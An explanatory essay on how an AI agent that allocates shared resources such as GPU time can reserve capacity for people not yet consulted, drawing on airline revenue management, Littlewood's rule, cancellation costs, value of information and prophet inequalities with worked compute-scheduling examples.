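# How AI agents should reserve options for people who have not yet been consulted

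## Dividing a shared resource before everyone has been asked

An AI agent that manages a shared resource, such as computing time, meeting rooms, a budget or a calendar, often has to hand out part of it before everyone has said what they want. Whatever it gives to the people who have already asked is gone by the time the others answer, but holding some back risks leaving it unused. Airlines have long faced the same problem in deciding how many cheap seats to sell early and how many to keep for business travellers who book in the last week, and much of the mathematics comes from that industry.

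Suppose a research institute has ten machines free for the next ten days, or 100 machine-days, and an agent must set the schedule tonight. Several teams have sent in requests that would fill every machine. The robotics team usually wants a share too, but it is away on a field trial and has not answered the agent's message. If the trial failed, the team will need no machines, but if it went well, the team may return with enough data to keep nine of them busy for all ten days. Stopping a training run halfway wastes the work already done, and machine time left unused tonight can't be recovered.

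Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, faces similar conditions. According to its paper *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026), about 150 researchers there share several thousand GPUs, the processors that train AI models, and at any moment their outstanding requests total two to three times the supply. For a while the institute gave important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever the owners had no experiment ready, while other teams waited.

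Agents have begun to take over these decisions. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling* (2025) tested a language model that chose which job to start next on a 256-processor cluster. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run on it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the research chief, disclosed this on the company's podcast, but the lab has not said how large the agents' share is.

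### Principals, present and absent

The robotics team is one of the agent's *principals*, the people or groups on whose behalf the agent acts and whose interests its decision should serve. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that answer to different people, uses the word in nearly the same way, for the user, team or organisation that an agent represents and must answer to. The protocol deals with disputes between such agents when nobody has the authority to decide for both sides. In the institute's case, a single agent has authority over all the machines, and the problem is that one principal has not given its view.

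An *absent principal* is a principal whose preferences the agent has not yet learned when it must commit to a decision. Absence in this sense has little to do with location, so a team down the corridor is absent if the agent does not yet know what it wants. *Elicitation* is finding out what a principal wants, by asking or by observing.

Formal work on agents with several principals tends to have the agent learn what people want before it acts. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), each person first does some work of their own. The agent infers each person's values from that work, then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The main concern is that a person who knows the agent is watching can exaggerate a preference to sway its choice. The remedy is to observe work whose results matter to the people doing it, so that pretending lowers their own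 payoff. In a small voting example with three voters and three options, a penalty of this kind cut the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. But everyone has to finish their demonstration before the agent acts. The test of the language-model scheduler has a similar setup, with all jobs submitted at time zero.

Under such assumptions, everyone is always present. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats service to several users as a formal decision problem, in which the agent should maximise a sum with a term for every user. The robotics team's term belongs in that sum too, but the agent cannot yet fill it in. Markets do not solve this problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses auctions in which people's agents bid for shared resources, but acknowledges that these auctions assume active participation by everyone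 whose preferences should count. People who have no agent, or do not want one bidding for them, would need some other arrangement, because waiting will not produce a bid from them.

### Commitment, reserve and release

A *commitment* is an allocation that the agent cannot undo, or can undo only with some loss or effort. Most commitments are of the second kind. Ai2 used to let researchers protect their jobs from interruption, and its on-call engineers ended up spending most of their ticket-response time negotiating the shutdown of protected jobs on machines that needed repair. The engineers could physically stop the jobs, but doing so meant lost work and time spent negotiating. An agent that counts on taking machines back later has to account for both.

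The *reserve* is the part of a resource that the agent withholds from present claimants for absent ones. Holding a reserve can leave much of the resource idle, even when the later claim is certain. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a large cluster making room for a training job whose size and arrival its operators knew in advance. The scheduler had to hold more than 1,200 nodes (the cluster's individual computers) for the job, and the share of nodes in use fell from 0.9 to below 0.5 before it arrived. An agent that holds machines for a team that may never ask for them also leaves capacity idle, with the further risk that the reserve is never needed.

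*Release* means giving unclaimed reserve back to those already present. Where release is easy, a reserve wastes much less of the resource. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, a maker of video-generation models, guarantees each team a quota, lends out any unused part, and interrupts the borrowers when the owner wants it back. This raised the company's GPU use by over 20 percentage points. The scheme works only if borrowers' jobs can be interrupted and owners can take the machines back at short notice. The schedulers of the 1,200-node reserve used a more cautious version. They predicted how long each waiting job would run and let short ones into the reserved zone.

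Without a reserve, the team that asks first can gain a large advantage. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes a cluster on which two teams have identical priority and entitlements, yet one runs job after job while the other's job waits in the queue indefinitely. This happens because the scheduler calculates fair shares at a single instant, without accounting for past use. The robotics team is in a weaker position than the waiting team because it hasn't submitted a job yet.

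### Four things the agent may not know

The agent may not know whether the absent principal will claim anything, what kind of thing the principal wants, how much of it the principal needs, or how much the claim is worth compared with those already made. A single message would not resolve these four uncertainties equally well.

The easiest question to settle is whether the robotics team will want any machines, since the team can answer it in one word, and a "no" would let the agent release the whole reserve at once. The amount is harder to settle because the team may not know it either. Ai2 says that predicting its own researchers' demand would require knowing the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. So even a prompt, honest answer from the field might be a range as wide as zero to ninety days.

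The team probably has a fair idea of the worth, but it also has a reason to overstate it. Ai2's old scheduler let users set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every scheduled job was labelled "high". Watching behaviour instead of asking can also fail. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, in which a search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee to keep them busy, and the users put infinite loops in their code. An agent may therefore still be unsure how to rank its principals after hearing from all of them, so the fourth gap can remain for present principals as well as absent ones.

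The size of a reserve doesn't determine what people can use it for. An agent dividing ten machines over ten days could hold back 40 machine-days by keeping four machines free throughout, or by keeping all ten free for the last four days. The first arrangement suits a long run on a few machines but is useless for a job that needs ten at once. The second can take that large job but would cut the long run short. People may also need access quickly. Some of Ai2's researchers wanted a GPU immediately so they could find a fault in their code while it was happening, and an allowance of hours didn't give them that. They started running jobs that did nothing so that they would have a machine to connect to when they needed one, in effect building private reserves out of the shared supply.

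How the agent should hold back machine-days depends on what it is uncertain about. If it doesn't know whether the absent team will want days, how many it will want, or how valuable they will be, the agent should reserve a number of days based on the range of amounts the team might claim, including zero, and the likely value of each day. If it doesn't know what kind of request the team will make, it should keep a range of uses possible by comparing how many plausible requests each arrangement of the leftover days could serve. Sometimes this takes nothing from the present teams. Two schedules may give them the same number of machine-days and leave the same number over, but the days left by one schedule can serve three kinds of request and those left by the other only one.

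### The compute example

To compare rules for choosing how much to reserve, suppose the agent in the compute example has 100 machine-days to divide. The present teams will take any amount, and each day is worth 1 to them. The absent team values each day it needs at 3 on the same scale, and its demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 90. The agent must fix the reserve before it learns that demand. Any reserved days the absent team does not claim are wasted, because by the time it answers, the present teams have settled their runs and can no longer use them.

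The set-up is heavily simplified. Machine-days are interchangeable, so the agent doesn't have to choose which kind to reserve. It also knows exactly what the absent team's claim is worth, and only the amount is uncertain. The rule about waste is stricter than Runway's actual practice, which lets other teams borrow idle machines in the meantime. The stricter rule is useful here because if the agent could release machines instantly and without penalty, it could reserve 90 days every time and lose nothing.

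If the agent reserves R days and the absent team turns out to want D, the present teams get 100 − R days at a value of 1. The absent team gets D days or R days, whichever is smaller, at a value of 3. The total is

(100 − R) + 3 × min(D, R).

If 50 days are reserved for the absent team and it needs 30, the present teams' 50 days are worth 50, the absent team's 30 days are worth 90, and 20 days go unused, for a total of 140.

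Someone who knew the demand in advance would have reserved exactly 30 days and reached 70 + 90 = 160. The best result possible with advance knowledge of all requests is called the *hindsight optimum*, or the prophet's value. For a demand of D days, it equals 3 × D + (100 − D), or 100 + 2D, because each day that goes to the absent team brings 2 more than it would have elsewhere. Demand averages 45 days, so the expected hindsight optimum is 100 + 2 × 45 = 190. The agent cannot reach that average with any fixed reserve, because the optimum requires a different reserve for each demand.

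A rule that must decide on each request as it arrives, without seeing later ones, is an *online algorithm*. Its *competitive ratio* is the smallest fraction of the hindsight optimum that it secures over all possible inputs. Ball and Queyranne (2009), in *Toward Robust Revenue Management*, brought this measure to the booking problem of airlines and hotels, and they point out that it requires no forecast of demand. For a reserve of 50 days in the compute example, the fractions look like this:

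| Absent team's demand | Value with 50 days reserved | Hindsight optimum | Fraction secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 140 | 160 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 200 | 280 | 0.71 |

The fraction is lowest for a demand of 0, and no demand between the rows gives a lower one, so this reserve has a competitive ratio of 0.5. The figure of 190 depends on how likely each demand is, so it would be lower if small demands were more common than large ones. The competitive ratio would stay the same because it doesn't depend on those likelihoods.

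### Five answers

The agent can grant the requests in front of it and leave the absent principal whatever remains. It can forecast later claims and reserve the amount that does best on average. It can express that reserve as a protection level (the number of units kept for a later or more valuable class of claims) or as a threshold (the lowest value at which it grants a request now). Without a forecast, it can choose the reserve that guarantees the largest fraction of what it could have achieved had it known the demand in advance. It can also set aside for each absent principal the share they would get in a fair division among all the principals. If it does not know what kind of thing the absent principal will want, it can choose the allocation that keeps the widest range of uses open.

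## The case for holding nothing back

To avoid leaving reserved machines idle, the agent can serve only the teams that have asked. It can also grant them everything on the condition that it may take some back, or delay the schedule until the robotics team has answered.

### Serving those present in full

In the compute example, serving the present teams in full yields 100, whatever the absent team turns out to want. Each reserved day gives up a certain 1 for a chance at 3. If the absent team has less than a one-in-three chance of claiming anything, even the first reserved day loses value on average, and the agent should reserve nothing.

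Some operators reserve a lot of computing capacity for demand that seldom comes. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, replayed a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs, where each AI model had enough GPUs for its own peak traffic. They estimate that up to 38% of the GPU time could have gone to other work under a loose limit on response times. The operator used about 3,000 more GPUs to keep models with no real traffic running, either for later tests or in case it needed to go back to them. The researchers chose lightly used models, so the idle share across all models is probably lower. On another cluster, *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that only 2.82% of reserved GPU time went to jobs that never used their GPUs, but this much narrower measure leaves out jobs that were idle only part of the time.

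Operations researchers call a rule *greedy* if it takes as much value as it can from the request at hand. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (Niazadeh and Udwani, 2026) contrasts this with hedging, which saves scarce resources for later requests. The greedy rule guarantees a minimum result without a forecast. Suppose every claim is worth between 1 and 3 per machine-day, and the agent grants each one until the machines run out. If they never run out, the agent has granted every claim, which is the best possible result. If they do run out, the 100 machine-days have yielded at least 1 each, and the best possible choice of claims would have yielded at most 3 each. The agent therefore always gets at least a third of the hindsight optimum. In the compute example, the worst case is a demand of 90, where the agent gets 100 out of a possible 280, or 36%.

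Greedy rules do better when resources soon come free again. *Leveraging Reusability* (2023) studies a matching problem in which each request takes one resource for a random length of time. If every resource in use has a probability of at least p of coming back at the next step, the greedy rule secures at least 1/(2 − p) of the best possible result. This guarantee is 50% if nothing comes back, 83% if p is 0.8, and 100% if resources always come back at the next step. An institute whose jobs all lasted a single day would hardly need a reserve, because ten machines would come free every morning.

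Current claimants can drop out too. Kapralov, Post and Vondrák (2012), in *Online submodular welfare maximization*, consider items that arrive one at a time, each given to whoever gains most from it at that moment. If people gain less from each further item, this rule guarantees at least half the total benefit that would have been possible with every item known in advance. They proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless two classes of computing problem that most experts think are different are the same. In their hardest cases, recipients drop out over time and the algorithm can't tell who will go next, so it gives items to people who could have waited while others leave without them.

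When the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived, governments had to choose between vaccinating more people immediately and keeping doses in reserve. US officials held back half of each week's supply for second doses of the two-dose Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. According to a modelling study described on Stanford's Scope blog, this was too conservative and needlessly delayed vaccination for many people. The government ended the reserve in January 2021. A Canadian model, covered in the Maclean's article *Why aren't governments reserving second doses of the COVID-19 vaccine anymore?*, estimated that sending out most early doses at once would avert an additional 23 to 29% of cases.

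But more vaccine was due every week, so officials could hope to cover the second doses from later deliveries. The institute's agent has no later delivery to count on. If the robotics team comes back with 90 days of work, no machines will be left, and the total will be 180 lower than it could have been. On average the policy brings in 100, compared with 160 for the best forecast-based reserve. The guarantee of a third also applies only to the total, so the agent can meet it even if it never gives the absent team anything.

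### Granting everything and reclaiming later

An agent that can take machines back doesn't need to leave them idle in the meantime. *Selling Banner Ads* (Babaioff, Hartline and Kleinberg, 2008) analyzes how well a seller can do by accepting requests now and canceling them if better ones arrive. Its example is web advertising, where publishers sell space up to a year ahead and may get a better offer later. In the simplest version, a seller has one item and requests arrive one by one. If the seller cancels an accepted request, it loses the value of that request and also pays a penalty of f times that value, where f is called the *buyback factor*.

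If the seller switches whenever a new request covers both the lost value and the penalty, the penalties from a run of small improvements can use up the whole gain. Suppose f is 1 and the requests are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, with each very slightly more than double the last. The seller switches ten times and ends up with a request worth 1,024, but has paid 1,023 in penalties.

Babaioff and colleagues therefore have the seller switch only when the new request is worth more than r times the current one, where

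r = 1 + f + √(f(1 + f)).

At f = 1, r is about 3.4. The seller turns down a request only if it already holds one worth at least 1/r as much, so its final request is worth at least 1/r of the best. Each cancelled request was also worth less than 1/r of its replacement, so all the penalties together come to less than f/(r − 1) of the final value. The seller keeps at least

(1/r) × (1 − f/(r − 1))

of the hindsight optimum. No rule without randomness can guarantee more.

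A seller who knows how the values are distributed can do much better. In *Prophet Inequalities with Cancellation Costs*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2024) found the best guarantee for this case, measured against what a seller who knew every value in advance would earn on average.

| Buyback factor | Fraction secured without a forecast | Fraction secured with known distributions |
|---|---|---|
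| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cancelling impossible | 0 | 0.50 |

The figures without a forecast are low because they hold for any values, including a first request worth a dollar and a later one worth a million. If no request is worth more than three times another, serving the people present guarantees a third, more than the 0.17 in the table.

*Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations* (Ekbatani, Feng and Niazadeh, 2022) shows that with several resources, the best guarantee without a forecast is about 63%, even when cancellation is free (f = 0). The agent may have put a request on a machine that a later request needs, when another machine would have done just as well. It can cancel the earlier request but can't move it to the other machine.

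In the compute example the agent has only one kind of resource and expects only one later claim. It grants all 100 days tonight, then takes back the D days that the absent team asks for. Each of these moves from a use worth 1 to a use worth 3 and costs c in disruption, for a gain of 2 − c. Demand averages 45 days, so the expected total is

100 + 45 × (2 − c).

At c = 0.2 this comes to 181. Reclaiming beats the best reserve's 160 as long as c is below about 0.67, and there is no point in reclaiming once c reaches 2. The present teams' days are worth 1 each, so c equals the buyback factor here. At c = 1, an agent following the cautious rule would not switch, because 3 is less than 3.4 times 1. But an agent that knows no further claims will follow should switch, since each reclaimed day still gains 1.

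The formula assumes that the team asks while the days are still unused, and c depends heavily on how much work an interruption destroys. Suppose a present team has one machine for a ten-day run and the agent takes back the last four days. If the run has not saved its progress, the first six days are wasted, a loss of 1.5 for each of the four days reclaimed. If every reclaimed day caused the same loss, the expected total would be 122.5, well below what a reserve achieves.

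Engineers can reduce the work lost when an owner takes back lent GPUs. Like Runway's scheme, the system that Shi and colleagues built lends out idle GPUs and takes them back on demand, but it can also copy the borrower's half-finished requests into ordinary memory and resume them later. In a four-hour test on one eight-GPU machine, borrowers got 22% more output from the same GPU time when the system resumed their requests than when it dropped them and started again. The owner's users waited about as long in both cases. Returning the machine quickly is just as important, because with a recovery time of four minutes instead of a few seconds, less than 8% of the GPU time would be available to lend.

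### The burden on those who lose their grants

Airlines compensate passengers they bump, and some television stations give advertisers another slot or a credit when a higher bidder takes their airtime. Compensation is an expense for a seller, but for an agent that serves everyone involved, it moves value from one principal to another. The wasted work is lost either way, so compensation can make reclaiming fairer without reducing the total loss. In their 2022 paper, Ekbatani and colleagues also warn that unrestricted cancellation undermines trust. Teams that expect to lose machines may avoid long runs or ask for more than they need.

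Doctors debated a much harder version of this problem in 2020, when hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. In *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) argue that there is no ethically relevant difference between taking a ventilator away and refusing it in the first place. They add that doctors who feel unable to withdraw ventilators may be reluctant to start treatment because they fear a later shortage. A ban on reclaiming ventilators would then lead doctors to keep some in reserve while patients who need them now go without.

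Many people see a modest difference between withdrawing a ventilator and withholding one. In a survey of the UK public, *Which factors should be included in triage?*, clear majorities would withdraw a ventilator to give it to someone with a better chance of survival in three of four scenarios. Support was somewhat lower than when respondents chose whom to treat in the first place. Some participants in a public deliberation, *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, thought it unfair to take a ventilator from someone who had already met the criteria for one.

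Reclaiming also does harm if the new claim is not in fact worth more. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied official rules to patients from the spring of 2020. Under those rules, about 94% of the rationed ventilators would have come from patients already on them. Of those patients, 45.8% survived, compared with 34.4% of the patients who would have received the ventilators instead. The compute example avoids this danger only because it assumes the agent knows the absent team's days are worth 3.

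A South African paper, *Prioritising 'already-scarce' intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, recommends telling families at the start that ventilation is a time-limited trial. Hospitals should agree on the length of the trial beforehand and avoid moving ventilators so quickly that nobody benefits. An agent could do the same by marking some machine-days as provisional when it grants them and guaranteeing each run a minimum length. Teams could then plan for the possible loss of those days, for instance by saving their progress before the provisional days begin.

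### Asking before committing

If the agent waits for the robotics team's answer, it can set aside exactly the number of days the team needs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a rule for deciding when a question is worth asking, based on decision theory from the 1960s. The agent estimates the best result it can expect if it acts now. It then estimates the best result it could get after each possible answer and averages these, weighting each answer by how likely it is. The difference between the two estimates is the *value of information*, and the agent asks only if this outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

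In the compute example, the agent can expect at most 160 without asking. If it learns the demand first, it always reaches the hindsight optimum, which averages 190. The answer is therefore worth 30, and waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than that. If all ten machines stand idle while the agent waits, the loss is 10 after one day, about 21 after two and about 34 after three, so it is worth waiting up to two days.

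The agent can get much of this value by asking only whether the team will need more than 45 days. If the answer is no, the best reserve is 30 days and the expected total is 130. If it is yes, the best reserve is 75 days and the expected total is 220. The average is 175, so the answer is worth 15, half as much as an exact figure, which the team may not have yet.

All this assumes the team answers honestly. If it says 90 regardless of its needs and the agent believes it, the expected total is 145, which is worse than not asking.

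Asking early also helps. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that depend on one person who is only sometimes available, in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can reply while it carries on. In the compute example, the present teams will get at least ten machine-days whatever the answer, so the agent could let them use all ten machines for the first day and lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow, provided they have jobs that take a day or less.

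### When no reply comes

The team may not reply in time. Suppose the agent leaves the machines idle for a day while it waits. If the team replies, the agent can expect 180. Otherwise it must fall back on a reserve with one day less to share out, and can expect 150. Waiting is better than acting tonight only if the chance of a reply within the day is more than one in three.

The length of a deadline affects how likely people are to respond. In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited 3,276 New Zealanders to fill in a five-minute survey in return for a donation to charity. ScienceAlert reported that 6.59% responded when given a week, 5.53% when given a month and 8.32% when given no deadline. In an earlier experiment that paid students to complete a questionnaire, having no deadline instead produced the lowest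 response rate, at 25%, compared with 60% for a five-day deadline and 42% for a three-week one. Colleagues will probably answer an agent more often than strangers answer a survey, but in both studies a short deadline drew more responses than a long one.

Many people who don't reply have forgotten. Knowles and colleagues describe a study by Taubinsky in which reminders raised completion by 15 percentage points when people had two days and by 31 points when they had three weeks. If people had been silent because they didn't care, a reminder would have made little difference. An agent should therefore send at least one reminder before it gives up, though each message interrupts someone. Several agents may be writing to the same team leader, and Wang and colleagues show that the best order for answering the agents' questions depends on everything in the queue. An agent that looks only at its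 own need can't work out that order.

Silence is evidence about what a team wants only if teams with different needs reply at different rates, and even then it may not be evidence of indifference. Suppose the field trial was equally likely to succeed or fail. A team busy with a successful trial might have a 40% chance of replying in time, and a team packing up after a failure might have an 80% chance. If no reply comes, the probability that the trial succeeded rises from 50% to 75%. An agent that took silence for a "no" would give away the machines when the team had become more likely to need them.

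Even when people reply, they may leave out what the agent most needs to know. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draw up plans, such as delivery routes, while a person knew facts missing from the agents' records. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, people left the correcting fact out of 43% of their replies. The agents' questions were also only somewhat better at uncovering facts that mattered than facts that didn't. Across four leading models, agents uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32 to 41% of similar facts that would not. If the robotics team answers "we'll need some machines" without mentioning dates, the agent has to ask about dates directly rather than assume that any will do.

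Some principals cannot be asked at all, such as a researcher who joins the institute next month or a team that doesn't exist yet. Waiting for them delays the work and brings no information. Reclaiming machine-days can still help them, but only if they arrive before the days are used up and know they can make a claim. In the meantime, the agent can look for other evidence, such as how many machine-days the robotics team used after its earlier field trials. Such records would give it only a range of likely demands, and it would still have to decide how much of that range to provide for.

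## Reserving by forecast, and what prophet inequalities guarantee

An agent can set a reserve from a range of likely demands if it can also judge how likely each demand is. The calculation is short for a resource that comes in small units, such as machine-days. When the whole resource has to go to one principal, the agent needs a threshold instead, and mathematicians have worked out how much of the best result possible in hindsight a good threshold secures.

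### Littlewood's rule

In the early 1970s the British airline BOAC began selling cheaper tickets to passengers who booked at least 21 days before departure. It then had to decide how many seats to keep for passengers who would book later at full fare. Ken Littlewood of BOAC proposed a solution in his 1972 paper *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings*. He aimed to maximise the revenue from each flight rather than the number of passengers.

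*Littlewood's rule* builds up the reserve one unit at a time. In the compute example, the present teams get a value of 1 from each machine-day. The first day in the reserve brings 3 if the absent team wants at least one day, the second brings 3 if it wants at least two, and so on, so each further day is less likely to find a use. The agent should keep adding days until the chance that the team claims one more, times the value of that claim, has fallen to the value of granting the day now:

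3 × P(D > y) = 1,

where D is the team's demand and y is the protection level. Since D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, the chance that it exceeds y is (90 − y)/90. This equals one third at y = 60.

If the agent reserves 60 days, the present teams get 40 days, worth 40. The absent team has a two-in-three chance of wanting fewer than 60 days, and in those cases it uses 30 on average. Otherwise it uses all 60. Its overall average is therefore 40 days, and the expected total value is 40 + 3 × 40 = 160. The reserve doesn't have to be exactly 60, since 50 or 70 days would still yield about 158.

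The best reserve is larger than the average demand of 45 because each reserved day that goes unused loses 1, while each day the reserve falls short loses 2. If the absent team's days were worth 2 each, the two losses would be equal and the best reserve would be 45, and if they were worth 1.5 each, it would be 30.

A less certain forecast can justify either a larger or a smaller reserve. Van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, show that if demand follows a bell curve, the best reserve is the average demand plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation, and that the multiple depends only on how much late claims are worth relative to present ones. Greater uncertainty justifies a larger reserve only when late claims are worth more than twice as much as present ones. Suppose demand averages 45 days and the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20. If late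 claims are worth three times as much as present ones, the reserve should rise from 49 days to 54. If they are worth 1.5 times as much, it should fall from 41 to 36.

A real forecast for the robotics team would also include the chance that the field trial failed and the team needs nothing. Suppose that chance is one half, and that after a success any demand up to 90 is equally likely. The agent then needs the value of y at which

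0.5 × (90 − y)/90 = 1/3,

which is 30. In the earlier example of a team too busy to reply, silence raised the probability of success from 50% to 75%. With 0.75 in place of 0.5, the reserve rises to 50 days.

### Several absent principals

Airlines sell many kinds of ticket, so they need a protection level for each. They usually *nest* these levels, which means that more valuable claims can draw on everything set aside for less valuable ones. In an example from Van Ryzin and Talluri with 30 seats and three fares, the airline protects 12 seats for the highest fare and 22 for the two highest together. With separate blocks of 12, 10 and 8 seats, the airline might turn away someone paying the highest fare while cheaper seats were still on sale.

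An agent with two absent teams can also reserve fewer days by forecasting their demand jointly. Suppose each team wants 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the two demands are independent, and all their claims are worth 3. Littlewood's rule gives each team a reserve of 24.3 days, or 48.6 in all. Applied to their combined demand, it gives 46 days, because high demand from one team often coincides with low demand from the other.

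Airlines have used both methods as shortcuts when there are many fare classes. In studies by Peter Belobaba, who devised both, the joint method consistently came within 0.5% of the best possible revenue, while adding up separate reserves could lose nearly 1.5%. Another study, using Lufthansa data, found that neither method was consistently better.

### Shrinking the reserve as the deadline nears

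As time passes, fewer late requests can still arrive, so the agent should release part of the reserve. Suppose a team is asking today for machine-days worth 1 each and will go elsewhere if refused. After today, only late requests can arrive, each for a single machine-day worth 3, and one arrives each day with probability one half. The agent should reserve another machine-day only if the chance that enough late requests will arrive to use it is above one third.

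| Days left | Units to protect | Chance that the last protected unit finds a use | Chance for one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 38% | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

Van Ryzin and Talluri prove more generally that, for a given number of units left, the value of one more unit never rises as the deadline approaches. Their proof assumes that requests at different times are independent, so a quiet week doesn't help predict the next one. This assumption fails for the robotics team, because its silence makes a large claim more likely. For a single team, the agent may have to raise the reserve first and release it only when the team can no longer use the machines.

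The agent also has to decide how much to keep in reserve once some late claims have arrived. If it forecast 12 claims in total and has met five, it should keep seven units. But if the claims it has met don't affect the number still to come, it should keep all 12. Airlines normally reduce the reserve by one unit for each claim they meet. They also recalculate their protection levels from time to time instead of after every booking, which van Ryzin and Talluri say is usually close to optimal.

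### Littlewood's rule in practice

American Airlines at first set aside a fixed share of seats on every flight for discount fares, but found that demand varied too much between flights. In January 1985 it introduced a system that set the number of discount seats for each flight. It could then match any rival's cheap fares without selling at a discount the seats that business travellers would have bought. PeopleExpress, a low-cost competitor, went from a profit of $60 million in 1984 to a loss of over $160 million in 1986. American estimated that its methods brought in an extra $1.4 billion over three years from about 1988.

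McGill and van Ryzin (1999), in their survey *Revenue Management*, point out that airlines make booking decisions millions of times a year, so they can safely aim for the best average. An agent with several principals may set one schedule for one field trial and have no later schedule in which to make up for a bad result. In the compute example, even the best reserve leaves an average of 20 of the 60 protected days unused, and the absent team still gets less than it wants one time in three.

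Airlines also account for customers who will buy an expensive ticket when the cheap ones are gone. Because some refusals bring in extra money this way, it is worth refusing more cheap bookings. An agent should leave this adjustment out, because the institute gains nothing when a refused team relabels its job as urgent, as Ai2's users did.

### When only one principal can have the resource

Suppose the institute has one lecture hall, free for one afternoon. Several groups may ask for it during the week, and each needs an answer on the day it asks. The agent knows the order in which they will come and the probability distribution of each group's value, but it learns the actual value only when the group asks. Until then, the group is an absent principal. The agent can reserve the hall for later groups only by refusing the group that is currently asking.

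A *prophet inequality* guarantees the agent a fraction of the expected hindsight optimum. In the late 1970s Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston proved that the agent can always secure half, as long as the groups' values are independent. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, notes that many authors credit D. J. H. Garling with the exact constant. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that the agent can secure this half with a single threshold, by fixing one number at the start of the week and granting the first request above it.

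Zhang's proof splits the agent's average result into two parts. Let M be the highest value among the groups, E[M] its average, τ the threshold, and p the chance that at least one value exceeds τ.

The *threshold part* counts only the first τ of the value the agent obtains. The agent grants the hall with probability p, so this part is p × τ.

The *surplus part* is the excess of the granted value over τ. A group can contribute to it only if the agent has refused everyone before that group. The chance of this is at least 1 − p, because the agent certainly reaches every group when no value exceeds τ. It also depends only on the earlier groups, so it has no connection with the group's own value. Each group therefore contributes at least 1 − p times its average excess over τ. The average excesses of all the groups add up to at least E[M] − τ, since the group with the highest value alone accounts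 for that much. Adding the two parts gives

agent's average ≥ p × τ + (1 − p) × (E[M] − τ).

Two choices of threshold make the right-hand side equal E[M]/2. The agent can set τ at the median of M, so that p is one half and the terms in τ cancel. It can also set τ at half the mean, E[M]/2, so that τ and E[M] − τ both equal E[M]/2, whatever p is. Zhang shows that every threshold between the two also works.

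### Why half is the limit

No rule can guarantee more than half. Suppose the first group values the hall at exactly 1. The second values it at 1/ε with a small probability ε, and otherwise has no use for it. If ε is 0.01, the second group's value is 100 one time in a hundred. The agent gets an average of 1 whether it grants the hall at once or waits. A prophet would wait only when the 100 was coming and take the 1 otherwise, for an average of

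0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

In general, the agent secures 1/(2 − ε) of the prophet's average, which approaches one half as ε shrinks.

The agent makes no mistake in this example, since nobody without foreknowledge could do better. A ratio of one half can therefore result from a future that was very hard to predict, and isn't by itself a sign of a bad decision. If the agent could approach the second group first, it would do as well as the prophet, because it would give the second group the hall if the value turned out to be 100 and otherwise give it to the first group.

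### A worked example with two groups

The agent usually does much better than the guaranteed half. Suppose there are two groups, and each group's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the half-mean threshold is 1/3.

The first group's value exceeds 1/3 two times in three and averages 2/3 when it does, so it contributes 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The agent refuses the first group one time in three, so the second group contributes a third as much, or 4/27. The total is 16/27, or 89% of the prophet's 2/3. No other single threshold does better here. The median threshold, about 0.71, yields only 0.43, or 64%, because it leaves the hall empty half the time.

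The best rule uses a different threshold for each group. The second group is the last, so the agent should grant its request whatever the value. That request is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent should grant the first group's request only if it is worth more than 1/2. Half the time the agent accepts a first request that averages 3/4, and half the time it waits for a second that averages 1/2. Its overall average is 5/8, or 94% of the prophet's. If another group of the same kind came before these two, its threshold would be 5/8, the average value of waiting. Like a protection level, the best threshold falls as fewer groups remain.

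A fixed threshold also has advantages, since the agent can announce it in advance, like a price, and needs to know only one number to set it.

### More units and better orders of arrival

With many units to allocate, good and bad luck tend to even out. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (2026) deals with k identical units and principals who each want one, with values from the same distribution. In that setting the agent can secure a fraction of about

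1 − 1/√(2πk)

of the prophet's average. This comes to 87% for 10 units and 96% for 100. The compute example has 100 units, yet the best reserve secures only 160 out of 190, or 84%. The late claims there all come from one team and depend on one field trial, so they don't even out. An agent should base its confidence on the number of independent claims, which may be far smaller than the number of units.

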